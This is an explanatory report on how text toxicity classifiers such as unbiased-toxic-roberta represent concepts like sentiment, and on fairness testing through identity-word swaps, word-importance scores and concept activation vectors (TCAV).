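# Latent features and human concepts in text classifiers, and what the gap between them means for fairness

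## What are input features, latent features and human concepts?

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to pieces of text. Mail providers use classifiers to catch spam, shops use them to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and websites use them to find abusive comments, a task that researchers call toxicity detection. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are very long formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the output fits examples that people have labelled, without programmers writing rules such as "count the insults".

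Researchers who look inside a trained network describe what they find in everyday terms, such as that a classifier uses negative sentiment or relies on gender. These claims matter for fairness, since a classifier treats two groups differently if it gives negative sentiment a lot of weight in comments about one group and hardly any in comments about the other. But the network contains only numbers. Researchers choose the name "negative sentiment" themselves, and it is hard to check whether the name fits.

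Toxicity detection illustrates the difficulty well. Laura Hanu built *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a free toxicity classifier, at Unitary, a company working on harmful online content. Hugging Face, which distributes it, counted 74,822 downloads in one month of mid-2026. The classifier learned from public comments, each rated by up to ten people. The rating scheme defined "toxic" as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make a reader leave the discussion. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) asked whether this classifier uses sentiment in the same way for every social group. Everything that follows builds on two footnotes in their paper, and understanding them requires knowing what happens to a sentence inside the network.

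### From a sentence to a probability

One of their example comments is "I saw these people. They are terrible." The classifier uses the RoBERTa network design, which Liu, Ott and colleagues developed at Facebook (*RoBERTa*, 2019).

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,265, each with an identification number. Common words are mostly single tokens, while rare words are split into pieces. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa* documentation page gives the example "Hello world", which becomes the four numbers 0, 31414, 232 and 2. The 0 and 2 mark the start and end of the text. If "Hello" has a space in front of it, its number changes from 31414 to 20920. The network then receives a different token for what a reader sees as the same word, and only through training can it learn to treat the two as the same.

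Next, the program looks up each number in a table and replaces it with a vector, an ordered list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update these vectors in sequence, each using information from the other tokens' vectors to change each token's vector. By the end, the vector for "terrible" can depend on whether "they" refers to people or computers. The vector that a layer produces for a text is called a representation.

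The classifier represents the whole comment with a single vector, the one for the start marker. The marker is the same in every text and has no meaning of its own, so its vector is a convenient place for a summary. Researchers call this vector the CLS vector, short for "classification".

The last part of the network is the classification head. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_roberta*, it multiplies the CLS vector by a table of weights, uses the tanh function to bring each resulting number between −1 and 1, and then takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each label. Each sum is called a logit and can be any number. The program converts a logit z into a probability p with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of one half.

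Nejadgholi and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.01 for "I saw these people.", which is a logit of about −4.6. Adding "They are terrible." raises the probability to 0.56 and the logit to about 0.24, while adding "They are wonderful." leaves the probability at 0.01. Logits are more useful than probabilities for this sort of comparison because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. For example, a change from 0.01 to 0.02 looks negligible but raises the logit by 0.7.

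All the weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained the network to guess hidden tokens in over 160 gigabytes of ordinary English text. In the second, called fine-tuning, Hanu trained it further on about 1.8 million labelled comments. The labels covered toxicity, its subtypes (such as insult, threat and identity attack) and the groups a comment mentions (Muslim, Jewish, female, Black and so on). There was no label for sentiment, so if the classifier has learned anything like sentiment, it did so because this helped with the other tasks, and the version that helped may not be the one a person would have picked.

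### Directions, dot products and gradients

A concept such as sentiment is usually thought to correspond to a direction in the space of 768-number vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with vectors of two numbers. The vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3), the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), and the representation of "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). According to the linear representation hypothesis, real networks also have a vector for every concept, and their representations are sums of these vectors.

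To measure how much "dogs" is in a representation, one can take its dot product with the "dogs" vector by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. For "dogs jump" that gives 2.6 × 2.0 + 1.5 × (−0.3) = 4.75. "Dogs" alone gives 4.09. "Jump" alone should give zero, but it gives 0.66 because the "dogs" and "jump" arrows point partly the same way. Even in this small example, a measurement along the "dogs" direction also picks up a little of "jump".

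A dot product with the representation shows what the representation contains, but not whether the classifier uses it. Finding that out requires the gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast the logit rises as each number in the representation increases slightly. The gradient's dot product with a direction gives the effect on the logit of a small step in that direction.

Suppose a made-up classification head uses tanh, like the real one, and computes the logit 3 × tanh(a) − tanh(b) from a representation (a, b). The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and about 0.07 at 2. For a comment with the representation (0, 0), the gradient is (3, −1). Suppose the direction (0.8, 0.6) stands for negative sentiment. Its dot product with the gradient is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the logit by about 0.18. For another comment, at (2, 0), the gradient is (0.21, −1) and the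 dot product is −0.43, so the same step lowers the logit.

The same direction can thus have opposite effects on a classifier's logit for two different texts. Asking whether a classifier is sensitive to a direction makes little sense without specifying the texts, so researchers usually test the direction on many texts and count how often the logit goes up.

### Three things called a feature

People who write about classifiers use "feature" to mean at least three things. An input feature is something present in the text the classifier receives, such as the token "terrible" or an identity term (a word that names a social group) like "Muslims". Anyone can check whether it is there. A latent feature is a pattern that the network has learned in its internal representation and can use in its decision. The most common candidate is a direction of the sort just described. A human concept is a category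 as people understand it, which they usually specify with a definition or examples.

Negative sentiment is a human concept, and no token stands for it. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score the importance of input features, therefore can't measure how much sentiment matters to a classifier. A researcher who wants to measure this has to look for sentiment in the classifier's representation.

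They define these terms in two footnotes. In the first, they reserve "feature" for "the latent representations of a semantic concept learned by a classifier", not the words and tokens of the input. In the second, they separate the concept of sentiment, "as defined by a human through a set of examples", from the feature of sentiment, which the classifier learns implicitly. They assume that the two are "closely aligned".

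The two footnotes are not fully consistent. In the first, a feature is the representation *of a concept*, so a pattern that matched no human concept wouldn't count as a feature. In the second, the match is a further assumption, which could be wrong. The second definition is better, because a classifier can have a stable, influential pattern that people have no word for, and one would still want to know about it. Much the same team returned to toxicity a year later and kept the first footnote's definition in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023).

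*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical analysis of features in language models, describes the supposed link between features and human concepts as a "critical yet often implicit assumption" of research on these features. It argues that being able to label a feature doesn't show that the feature is a concept people use in their own thinking, or that the label captures what the feature does in the computation.

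Some definitions still assume that features match human concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) defines feature vectors as directions "that correspond to human-interpretable concepts", such as honesty or deception. Researchers also disagree about which part of the network the word "feature" refers to. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it can mean a single neuron, a direction, or an entry in a large dictionary of patterns learned by a second network, and the confusion reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

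Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal pattern, and its content, which is what the pattern represents. "Feature" can mean either a vehicle, such as a direction, or a content, such as positive sentiment. Separating the two lets us ask what makes a given pattern represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things. The same question arises for a toxicity classifier. On "They are terrible", separate patterns for unpleasant words, hostility towards people and insulting adjectives could all become active together, and a researcher who only tried sentences like that could call any of them "negative sentiment".

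### Negative sentiment and toxicity

These patterns can occur separately in more complex sentences, which also show why a classifier should not equate negative sentiment with toxicity.

Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that negative sentiment is neither sufficient nor necessary for toxicity, meaning that a text can have negative sentiment without being toxic, or be toxic without it. Their example of the first is "Muslims are grieving", which has a negative sentiment but abuses nobody. Their example of the second is "You are so smart for a woman", which most readers find insulting although its sentiment word, "smart", is positive.

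In 2023 Nejadgholi and colleagues added that offensive jokes, stereotypes and microaggressions can be abusive without negative words, while "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" contains one and is harmless. They grant that a negative word can determine whether a particular sentence is abusive: "I know these people. They are disgusting" might not be abusive with a different last word. Across texts in general, negative words are strongly correlated with abuse, but a classifier that treats this correlation as a rule will tend to flag people who are describing the discrimination they have suffered.

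The example with "smart" shows toxicity without negative sentiment only if sentiment is a property of words, so that a sentence with a positive word in it counts as positive. If sentiment is an attitude towards somebody, the sentence is negative, because it expresses a low opinion of women. The example with "grieving" also depends on the definition, because the word is unpleasant but the sentence expresses no hostility towards Muslims.

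A negative attitude, like a negative word, is not sufficient for toxicity. Another example from the 2022 paper, "I don't like these computers. They are terrible", contains both and is not toxic. Whether toxicity can occur without a negative attitude is less clear, and probably depends on what one counts as toxic.

A word list and a concept are different even when they share a name. The 2022 study defined levels of sentiment by adjectives rated from very negative to very positive, which is closer to a word list. The pattern the classifier has learned is a third thing. Unitary warns that the classifier is likely to label a comment with swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. For profanity, at least, the learned pattern looks much closer to a list of words than to the concept of rudeness that the raters worked from.

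### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

These distinctions matter mainly because fairness involves more than results. Outcome fairness, which concerns only results, is judged by comparing predictions or error rates across groups. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires a classifier to identify the same share of actual positives in every group. For toxicity, that could mean catching the same share of toxic comments about women as about men. Checking this requires labelled examples and the classifier's output, but no knowledge of the network's internals.

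Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues approached it by asking people which inputs a decision may use. They asked 100 American online workers whether it was fair to use each of nine pieces of information about a criminal defendant to predict whether the defendant would offend again. For the number of prior offences, 95% said yes, compared with 44% for age, 26% for gender and 21% for race. Support for using race doubled to 42% when workers were told it would make the prediction more accurate, and fell to 17% when they were told it would make Black people more likely to get a high risk score.

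From these answers they computed each classifier's process fairness, which is the share of people who find every one of its inputs fair. They then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of inputs. The most accurate was right 68.1% of the time but had a process fairness of only 0.12. Among classifiers with at least one input, the one with the highest process fairness used only the number of prior offences. It scored 0.95, with an accuracy of 63.0%.

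Later surveys found a similar order of preference. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), 91.5% of participants would use criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, lists reasons behind such judgments, including whether the person had a choice about the feature, how reliably it can be measured, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it is causally relevant. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, 2018) surveyed 576 people and found that they disagreed a good deal about particular inputs.

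Nejadgholi and colleagues consider a different side of procedural fairness, which is the one that matters for the rest of this report. They call a process fair if it gives the same consideration the same weight for every group. Their example is the Harvard admissions lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs argued that the university gave the academic and extracurricular achievements of Asian-American applicants less weight than those of white applicants. Universities can acceptably consider achievements, and the complaint was about the unequal weight given to them.

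Both versions are easy to apply when the considerations are columns in a table. "Number of prior offences" is a named input, so researchers can ask people about it or compare its weight across groups. A text classifier's inputs are tokens. People can't sensibly judge whether it is fair to use token 20920, and the considerations they do care about, such as whether a comment is hostile, are not among the inputs. A researcher has to find these considerations in the representation and name them, and the names depend on the assumption in the second footnote.

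Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded that the classifier does not use sentiment, a human concept, in the same way for all groups. They measured how the logits respond to small steps along latent features, which are directions that they had computed from example sentences. If those directions capture negative sentiment, the conclusion is about sentiment. If they capture insulting adjectives, or some mixture that no one has a word for, the response still differs between groups, but it is a response to something other than negative sentiment, and the difference may or may not be unfair.

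## What do tests that swap identity words show, and what do they miss?

Researchers were testing toxicity classifiers for unfairness years before anyone looked for sentiment in the classifiers' representations. They grouped comments by the identity terms in them, or swapped one term for another, and compared the classifier's scores. These tests, which work with input features, are still widely used, and for some purposes nothing has replaced them.

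### Identity terms in the training data

Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data. Their classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. When the training data contains few harmless uses of a word, a network can reduce its training error by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

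To measure this identity-term bias, they filled templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]" with about fifty identity terms, which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t, they computed the false positive rate FPR_t, the share of harmless sentences containing t that the classifier flags. They added up the differences from the overall rate, Σ|FPR − FPR_t|, which is zero if every term has the same false positive rate. They calculated a second sum in the same way for false negatives, the toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

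The remedy was to add 4,620 harmless texts from Wikipedia articles containing the worst-affected terms. The false-positive sum fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, and the false-negative sum by 16%. Adding the same number of random texts from Wikipedia articles didn't help, so the improvement came from the balance of terms rather than more data. The classifier sorted ordinary comments about as well as before.

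Error rates depend on the threshold, the score above which a website treats a comment as toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore used a measure that needs no threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect sorting. They computed it three times for each group:

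- toxic against harmless comments, all about the group;
- harmless comments about the group against toxic comments from the rest of the data;
- toxic comments about the group against harmless comments from the rest.

One of their simulations shows why a single AUC isn't enough. The simulated classifier gives much higher scores to all comments about one group. The order of comments within the group stays the same, so the first AUC is a perfect 1.0. The second drops to 0.76, which means that a harmless comment about the group outscores a toxic comment about something else almost a quarter of the time. Testing the classifier only on comments about that group would miss this problem. Two further measures compare the score distributions directly and detect shifts too small to change the order.

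Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of the Perspective API, Jigsaw's free online service for scoring toxicity. The first version tended to score harmless template sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual" as high as toxic sentences. The sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with the rebalancing remedy, showed less of this bias but still had some. Scores for short comments about Black and Asian people did not improve. Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups, so rebalancing seems to help mainly the terms on the list.

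They also collected 1.8 million real comments, on which Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* was later trained. For 450,000 of these, raters marked which groups the comment referred to. The raters could recognise references without the usual identity terms, such as a comment on same-sex marriage or a description of atheists that never uses the word "atheist". Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. The collection is itself unbalanced, since 28% of the comments about homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

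### Swapping one word

Comments about different groups also differ in topic, length and tone, so a difference in error rates could have many causes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, kept everything else fixed by changing only the identity term. Their measure for a comment x is

gap(x) = average over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where f is the toxicity probability and x′ runs through the copies of x with another identity term in place of the original. A classifier has counterfactual token fairness if no swap moves the probability by more than a small tolerance.

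Their unmodified classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity probability of 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "straight" lowered the probability to 0.02, with "Christian" to 0.04, with "Jewish" to 0.28 and with "Muslim" to 0.46. If these four were the only replacements, the gap for the original sentence would be the average drop, (0.96 + 0.94 + 0.70 + 0.52) / 4 = 0.78.

Swapping identity terms and comparing error rates across groups can reveal different problems. A classifier can pass the swap test and still make more errors on comments about one group, for example because those comments are harder to judge. It can also fail the swap test even though its error rates on real comments are equal across groups.

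Garg and colleagues tested three remedies on 35 identity terms and held out others to see whether the remedies would also work on those. Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier's input indicates that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged. Logit pairing adds a penalty λ|g(x) − g(x′)| to the training loss, where x is a comment, x′ is a copy with its identity terms swapped, g is the logit and λ sets the penalty's strength.

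| Measure | Unmodified | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on harmless comments, listed terms | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Gap on harmless comments, held-back terms | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| Difference between terms in share of harmless comments passed | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| Difference between terms in share of toxic comments caught | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.112 |
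| Score for "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Score for "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

None of the remedies hurt overall performance, since the AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. But blindness treats the last two example sentences equally by labeling both toxic, which satisfies the formula without helping anyone. The gap for held-back terms hardly changed under any remedy, so the classifiers had mostly learned to ignore particular words.

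Blindness and logit pairing also worsened equality of opportunity, meaning that the classifier caught toxic comments less evenly across identity groups. The classifier trained with logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments in the test set that contained identity terms and that the unmodified classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of these, swapping the identity term could have changed the correct label. A classifier that has learned to disregard the term will tend to miss such comments.

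### Which words influenced the score

Word-importance methods estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, so they can show whether an identity term contributed. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results; the weights are the importance scores. SHAP measures how much each word changes the output when words are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. A long text has too many orders to try, so programs estimate this average from a sample. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up the gradient along the way, so that the scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. Occlusion, the simplest method, hides one word and records how the output changes.

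*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether word-importance scores help with fairness in hate speech detection. It compares 16 variants of word-importance methods on comments about race, gender and religion. The models are two fine-tuned classifiers (BERT and RoBERTa) and three general-purpose language models prompted for a yes-or-no answer (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B).

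The first was whether importance scores can identify biased predictions. They measured a prediction's bias by how much its probability changed when they swapped the identity terms, and correlated this change with the importance of the terms. For BERT and race, the correlation was 0.62 for occlusion, or 0.66 ignoring the sign of the score. Integrated gradients gave 0.45 to 0.57, depending on how the researchers combined the numbers for each word, and a version of SHAP gave only 0.21. For Qwen3-4B, the best method gave 0.32 and SHAP 0.02. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect bias effectively. That seems fair for BERT, but the correlation of 0.32 for Qwen3-4B leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained.

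Asking the language model directly whether bias had influenced its previous answer worked even worse. Qwen3-4B answered yes for 86 of 4,000 predictions. Swapping identity words changed those 86 predictions by an average of 0.065 percentage points, compared with 2.59 points for the others.

The second question was whether importance scores can pick the fairest of several models. The researchers ranked seven versions of each classifier, and four ways of prompting each language model, by how much importance they gave to identity terms. For ranking models by sensitivity to swaps, no importance score consistently did as well as running the swap test on 200 to 500 other comments, which put the language models in exactly the right order. For ranking them by differences in error rates between groups, neither importance scores nor measurements on the other comments did better than chance.

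Their third question was whether penalising the importance of identity terms during training makes a classifier fairer. It often did. With integrated gradients, BERT and race, the difference between groups in missed toxic comments fell from 8.85 to 2.14 percentage points, while accuracy dropped from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the difference in false alarms grew from 1.04 to 3.34 points, even when they took that measure into account in tuning the penalty.

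Augmentation with swapped copies was more effective here than in Garg and colleagues' experiments. It reduced the average effect of a race swap on BERT from 3.17 points to 0.50. But the difference in missed toxic comments between the two racial groups rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Garg and colleagues had found the same kind of trade-off with logit pairing.

The first result is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues defined bias by a swap test and then found that importance scores partly predict it. Occlusion hides the same word that the swap test replaces, so we should expect some agreement. A high correlation with the swap test is no evidence that importance scores would reveal unfair treatment that swapping misses.

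### Swaps that change the meaning

A swap test assumes that both versions of a comment deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a counterexample, because people use "gay" but not "straight" as an insult. They call such pairs asymmetric. They expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they concentrated on harmless comments when measuring the gap between the two versions' scores. They admit that there are exceptions, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic with "white power".

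Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked people which pairs of comments deserve equal treatment. They produced the pairs by replacing words from a list, by training a network to rewrite mentions of a group, and by asking the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the comment. American crowd workers then judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair and keep the other.

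Nine workers judged each of 720 text pairs that swapped male and female, Black and white, or Christian and Muslim. The majority said it would be unfair to treat the two texts differently for 97.5% of the pairs made by word replacement, 96.2% of the pairs from the network and 93.7% of those from GPT-3. Only 83% to 86% of individual answers were the same, so the majority figures leave out some disagreement.

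In a random sample of 500 pairs from a larger collection, the majority fell to 78.8%, and 70.9% of individual answers agreed, probably because this collection also contained swaps between different kinds of group. One comment teased "you boys" for not going fishing on vacation, and its copy said "you Hindus", which reads as mockery of a religion. Other replacements made no sense, such as "black house" for "white house".

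A program that could recognise the asymmetric pairs would solve much of this problem, but Dorner and colleagues had limited success in building one. They trained a classifier on about 5,500 human judgements. At its standard threshold, it found only 29% of the pairs that people thought could be treated differently. A much lower threshold raised this to 47% but made the classifier wrongly reject more good pairs.

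Logit pairing made a toxicity classifier more consistent when it used a wider range of swaps. On pairs of comments that people had judged to deserve equal treatment, the unmodified classifier gave both comments the same label 82.1% of the time. Training with swaps of the original fifty terms raised this to 92.8%, and training with the full range of rewrites raised it to 96.5%. With the full range, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, fell from 88.2% to 85.9%.

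The choice of judges also matters. Dorner and colleagues warn that their workers all lived in the United States and were not experts in discrimination law or the people moderation directly affects. They advise against using the judgements to certify real systems, and suggest that in some settings a single objection might be enough to require equal treatment.

### Unfairness with no word to swap

Some sentences refer to a group through several words. Turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews requires changing both "Christians" and "church". Dorner and colleagues showed that a language model can do this kind of rewriting. Other cases are harder because what should change is not an identity term.

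Tests that swap identity words can miss bias against a dialect. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) distinguish explicit bias, which is against texts that contain identity terms, from implicit bias, which depends on who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues cite 2019 work by Maarten Sap and others that found hate speech detectors biased against African-American English. A comment in this dialect may mention no group, so a swap test has no word to replace and shows no gap. Researchers can translate the whole comment into standard English and compare the scores, but they have to be sure the translation is faithful to the original's meaning and equally rude.

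A single swap also can't show whether a classifier gives a concept such as hostility more weight for some groups than for others. Suppose that replacing one group's name with another's in "I saw these [group]. They are terrible." raises the logit by 1. The new name may add 1 to the logit of every comment that contains it, or the classifier may give hostility more weight when that group is the target. The test result is the same in both cases, but only the second is the unequal weighting of a consideration that Nejadgholi and colleagues call procedurally unfair.

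Repeating the swap in "I saw these [group]." would help to tell the two apart. If the logit also rises by 1 there, the name alone explains the difference. If it doesn't rise, the name and "terrible" interact. But this result would hold only for "terrible", and people can express hostility in many other ways. A conclusion about hostility in general requires either a large set of texts that vary the concept itself or a way to find the concept inside the classifier.

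### Testing from the outside

Defenders of word-level tests can reply that outsiders can run them. Anyone who can send text to a classifier and read its score can swap "gay" for "straight" and compare the results, whereas searching for directions in the representation requires the network's weights, which companies often keep secret. The tests also measure the output, which is what affects users. Someone whose harmless comment is removed has the same complaint whether the network relied on a word, a latent feature or something nobody has identified.

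This reply is convincing when the goal is to detect a problem. Wang and colleagues found that the plain swap test beat every more elaborate method for comparing models' sensitivity to identity terms, which directly supports the reply.

A score gap of 0.78 is weaker evidence of what users experience, because that depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment with the word "gay" too high. If the website deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay are disadvantaged. If moderators instead review the highest scores first and publish whatever is acceptable, those people's comments appear sooner than everyone else's.

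Outside testers also depend on the owner to keep the classifier available. Borkan and colleagues demonstrated their measures on Perspective, which will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Once the service closes, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat earlier measurements on it or examine why its scores differed between groups.

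Jigsaw says the reason is that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool. Some websites have already switched to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply says that Discourse customers use the company's AI plugin, which does the same job and can adapt to each community's rules. Swap tests also work on these systems, and results from Wang and colleagues show that they are needed. With basic instructions, Qwen3-4B's toxicity probability changed by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points when the identity terms were swapped. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the average change to 1.7 to 2.0 points.

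## How is a human concept measured inside a text classifier?

To find a concept inside a classifier, researchers need examples of it, a way to turn them into a direction in the representation, and a test of how the output responds to that direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) combined these in a method called "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV). They developed it for image classifiers, where the standard example is testing whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. Nejadgholi and colleagues used it to test whether negative sentiment matters to a toxicity classifier.

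### Presence and use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's representations of texts with and without a concept, without changing the network. If the probe can sort texts it wasn't trained on by whether they contain the concept, the representations contain information that predicts the concept.

That information may not show up in the network's output. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, asked four language models whether sentences from company reports and news articles dealt with social matters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 80% to 84% of the time, while linear probes on the same models' representations reached about 92%. Some of this gap may arise because the probes were trained on sentences labelled by experts, so they could learn the experts' idea of what counts as "social", which the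 models had to infer.

A network can also contain a concept and make no use of it. Suppose a representation has two numbers, a and b, the logit is a − b, and texts with a certain concept have both numbers higher by 1. A probe can detect the concept from a + b. But raising both numbers by 1 doesn't change a − b, so the concept has no effect on the classifier's decision. (A probe can also be accurate because it detects something that merely accompanies the concept, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found with images.)

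TCAV tests whether a classifier uses a concept by taking the dot product of the gradient and the concept's direction. In this example, the gradient is (1, −1) and the concept's direction is (1, 1), so the dot product is zero and the classifier doesn't respond to the concept.

"Use" here means only that the logit would respond to a small step in the representation, as measured by the gradient. This doesn't show that negative sentiment in an actual comment caused that comment's score, and the step may lead to a representation that no real text would produce.

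### The procedure, step by step

Let x be a text and f(x) its representation at the layer under study. Let h be the rest of the network, which turns a representation into the logit for one label, such as toxicity. The researcher then does the following:

1. Collect a probe dataset for the concept C, made up of texts with the concept and usually also texts without it, which are often random.
2. Run these texts through the network and record f(x) for each.
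3. Compute a concept activation vector (CAV) v from the recorded representations. It has as many numbers as the representation and should point towards texts with the concept.
4. Choose a separate set X of test texts, and for each text x compute the sensitivity S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε, as the step size ε goes to zero. This equals ∇h(f(x)) · v, the dot product of the gradient ∇h with the CAV.
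5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of test texts with S(x) > 0.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with CAVs from other samples of examples, and test whether the scores differ from what a meaningless concept would give.

The choice of test inputs affects what the score means. Kim and colleagues used inputs that belong to the class, such as photographs of zebras. Nejadgholi and colleagues used 1,000 random tweets, so their scores measure how the classifier would respond if ordinary text became slightly more negative. The score for comments that are already toxic could be different, because the gradient changes from text to text.

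The measurement also depends on the layer. Nejadgholi and colleagues used the CLS vector, which the classification head turns directly into logits, so their gradients describe only how the head responds. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that in image networks, CAVs for the same concept at different layers affect the output differently, and they recommend testing several layers.

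Kim and colleagues tested TCAV, again with images, on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relied on the captions would do badly on photographs without them, so its accuracy there showed whether it had learned to use the captions or the image. The TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely.

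### Defining a concept with templates

Photographs of striped objects define "striped" reasonably well. Concepts in text are harder to define by example, because a collection of negative comments will probably differ from other comments in topic, length and target as well as sentiment, and a CAV can pick up any of these differences.

Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore generated their examples. They started from a lexicon in which people had rated the pleasantness of 20,000 English words, and rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1. They divided this range into five levels, from "very negative" (−0.75 and below) to "very positive" (0.75 and above). For each level, they picked 100 common adjectives that can describe people and put each one into the template "They are [adjective]."

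This takes little work, and nobody has to label the sentences for toxicity, which would be impossible anyway because "They are terrible" may be about immigrants or computers. The template also makes it easy to change one thing at a time. Replacing "They" with the name of a group gives a new concept, the association of a sentiment with that group. Nejadgholi and colleagues (2023) used the same approach with 368 words for disgust and anger from a different lexicon.

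The drawback is a narrow definition of sentiment. Every example applies a single adjective to somebody in a short, plain sentence, so strictly speaking, the 2022 study tested the concept of calling someone something negative. The examples include no sarcasm, complaints or insults without an adjective, and the study acknowledges that its results may not carry over to other ways of expressing sentiment.

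### Three ways to compute the direction

Kim and colleagues computed the CAV by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of representations. The classifier finds weights w and a number b that make w · f(x) + b positive for texts with the concept and negative for the others, as far as possible. The boundary between the two sides is a plane (in 768 dimensions, a hyperplane), and the CAV is w, the direction perpendicular to it. The 2023 toxicity study used the same method.

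The 2022 study instead calculated each CAV as the mean representation of 50 randomly chosen examples of the concept. It did not use texts that lacked the concept.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed the Pattern-CAV, which is the average representation of examples with the concept, m₊, minus the average of those without it, m₋. A probe predicts the concept label t (1 or 0) from the representation f(x), but they looked for the vector that best predicts f(x) from t. This vector is the covariance of f(x) and t divided by the variance of t. If a share p of the examples has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so dividing leaves m₊ − m₋.

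#### Why the normal can point the wrong way

The direction that best separates two sets of texts may not be the direction in which the concept changes the representation. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first number of a representation and leaves the second unchanged, while unrelated variation moves both numbers up and down together. A linear classifier can cancel much of this variation by subtracting part of the second number from the first. If the shared variation has a variance of 1 and each number also has its own noise with a variance of 0.1, a formula derived by Pahde and colleagues gives (1, −0.83) as the least noisy direction. This is about 40 degrees away from the concept's true direction, (1, 0). The difference between the two sets' averages recovers the true direction, apart from sampling error.

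The normal also depends on units. If one number in the representation is multiplied by a thousand, the concept's effect on it is also multiplied by a thousand, but the number's weight in a logistic classifier trained without a penalty on its weights is divided by a thousand.

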